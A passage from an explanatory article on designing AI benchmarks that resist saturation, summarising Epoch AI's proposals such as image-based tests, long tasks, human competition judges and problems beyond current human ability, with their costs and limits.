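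Giving up text-only tasks may be the easiest option. Epoch AI thinks one person could still make an interesting test with images, like its own trial with furniture instructions, in about a week. If so, using images needn't add much to the build time. A small informal test would still need a proper human baseline and enough questions to distinguish similar models before anyone could rely on it for more than a rough impression.

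Epoch AI suggests testing models on longer tasks. A model could play many card games in a row and learn from earlier games as people do, or build a large piece of software, such as a compiler that matches the ones programmers already use. But long tests can still become outdated quickly. On GraphWalks, which tests whether models can process very long inputs, Claude Mythos scored 80%, while all earlier scores were below 40%.

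For work that is hard to grade, researchers could use the people who already judge it. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. Epoch AI suggests doing the same for research papers, law review articles and short-story competitions. Researchers wouldn't have to invent a scoring system, but a yearly competition produces few results and can't be rerun whenever a developer releases a model. Judges may also disagree more about a story than about a proof.

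Akhtar and colleagues found that open answers gave no clear protection against saturation. This finding has limited relevance here because many open answers are short and easy for software to grade, while writing a publishable article requires much more of a model.

A benchmark that doesn't need people to outperform AI can use tasks that people can't yet do, or can always do a little better. FrontierMath: Open Problems uses math problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a computer can check. In other tests, models must make programs run faster or improve another AI model through further training. On one of these, PostTrainBench, the best result in Epoch AI's article was 51.1%, and human ability doesn't limit how high scores can go.

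Such tests don't need a human score as their ceiling, which can save the cost of finding experts for a baseline. They can still stagnate if the leading models all solve the same few problems. The problems are also hard to find, because each must be beyond current human ability but have a solution that software can verify.

Epoch AI expects these designs to take extra time and money but doesn't give figures. If it is right, most of them would take longer to build but stay useful for longer, and developers might also adopt them more slowly if they are expensive to run. The argument for these designs relies on examples of what models could not yet do in May 2026. Comparing how long these tests and ordinary ones released at the same time stay useful would show whether the extra work is worthwhile.
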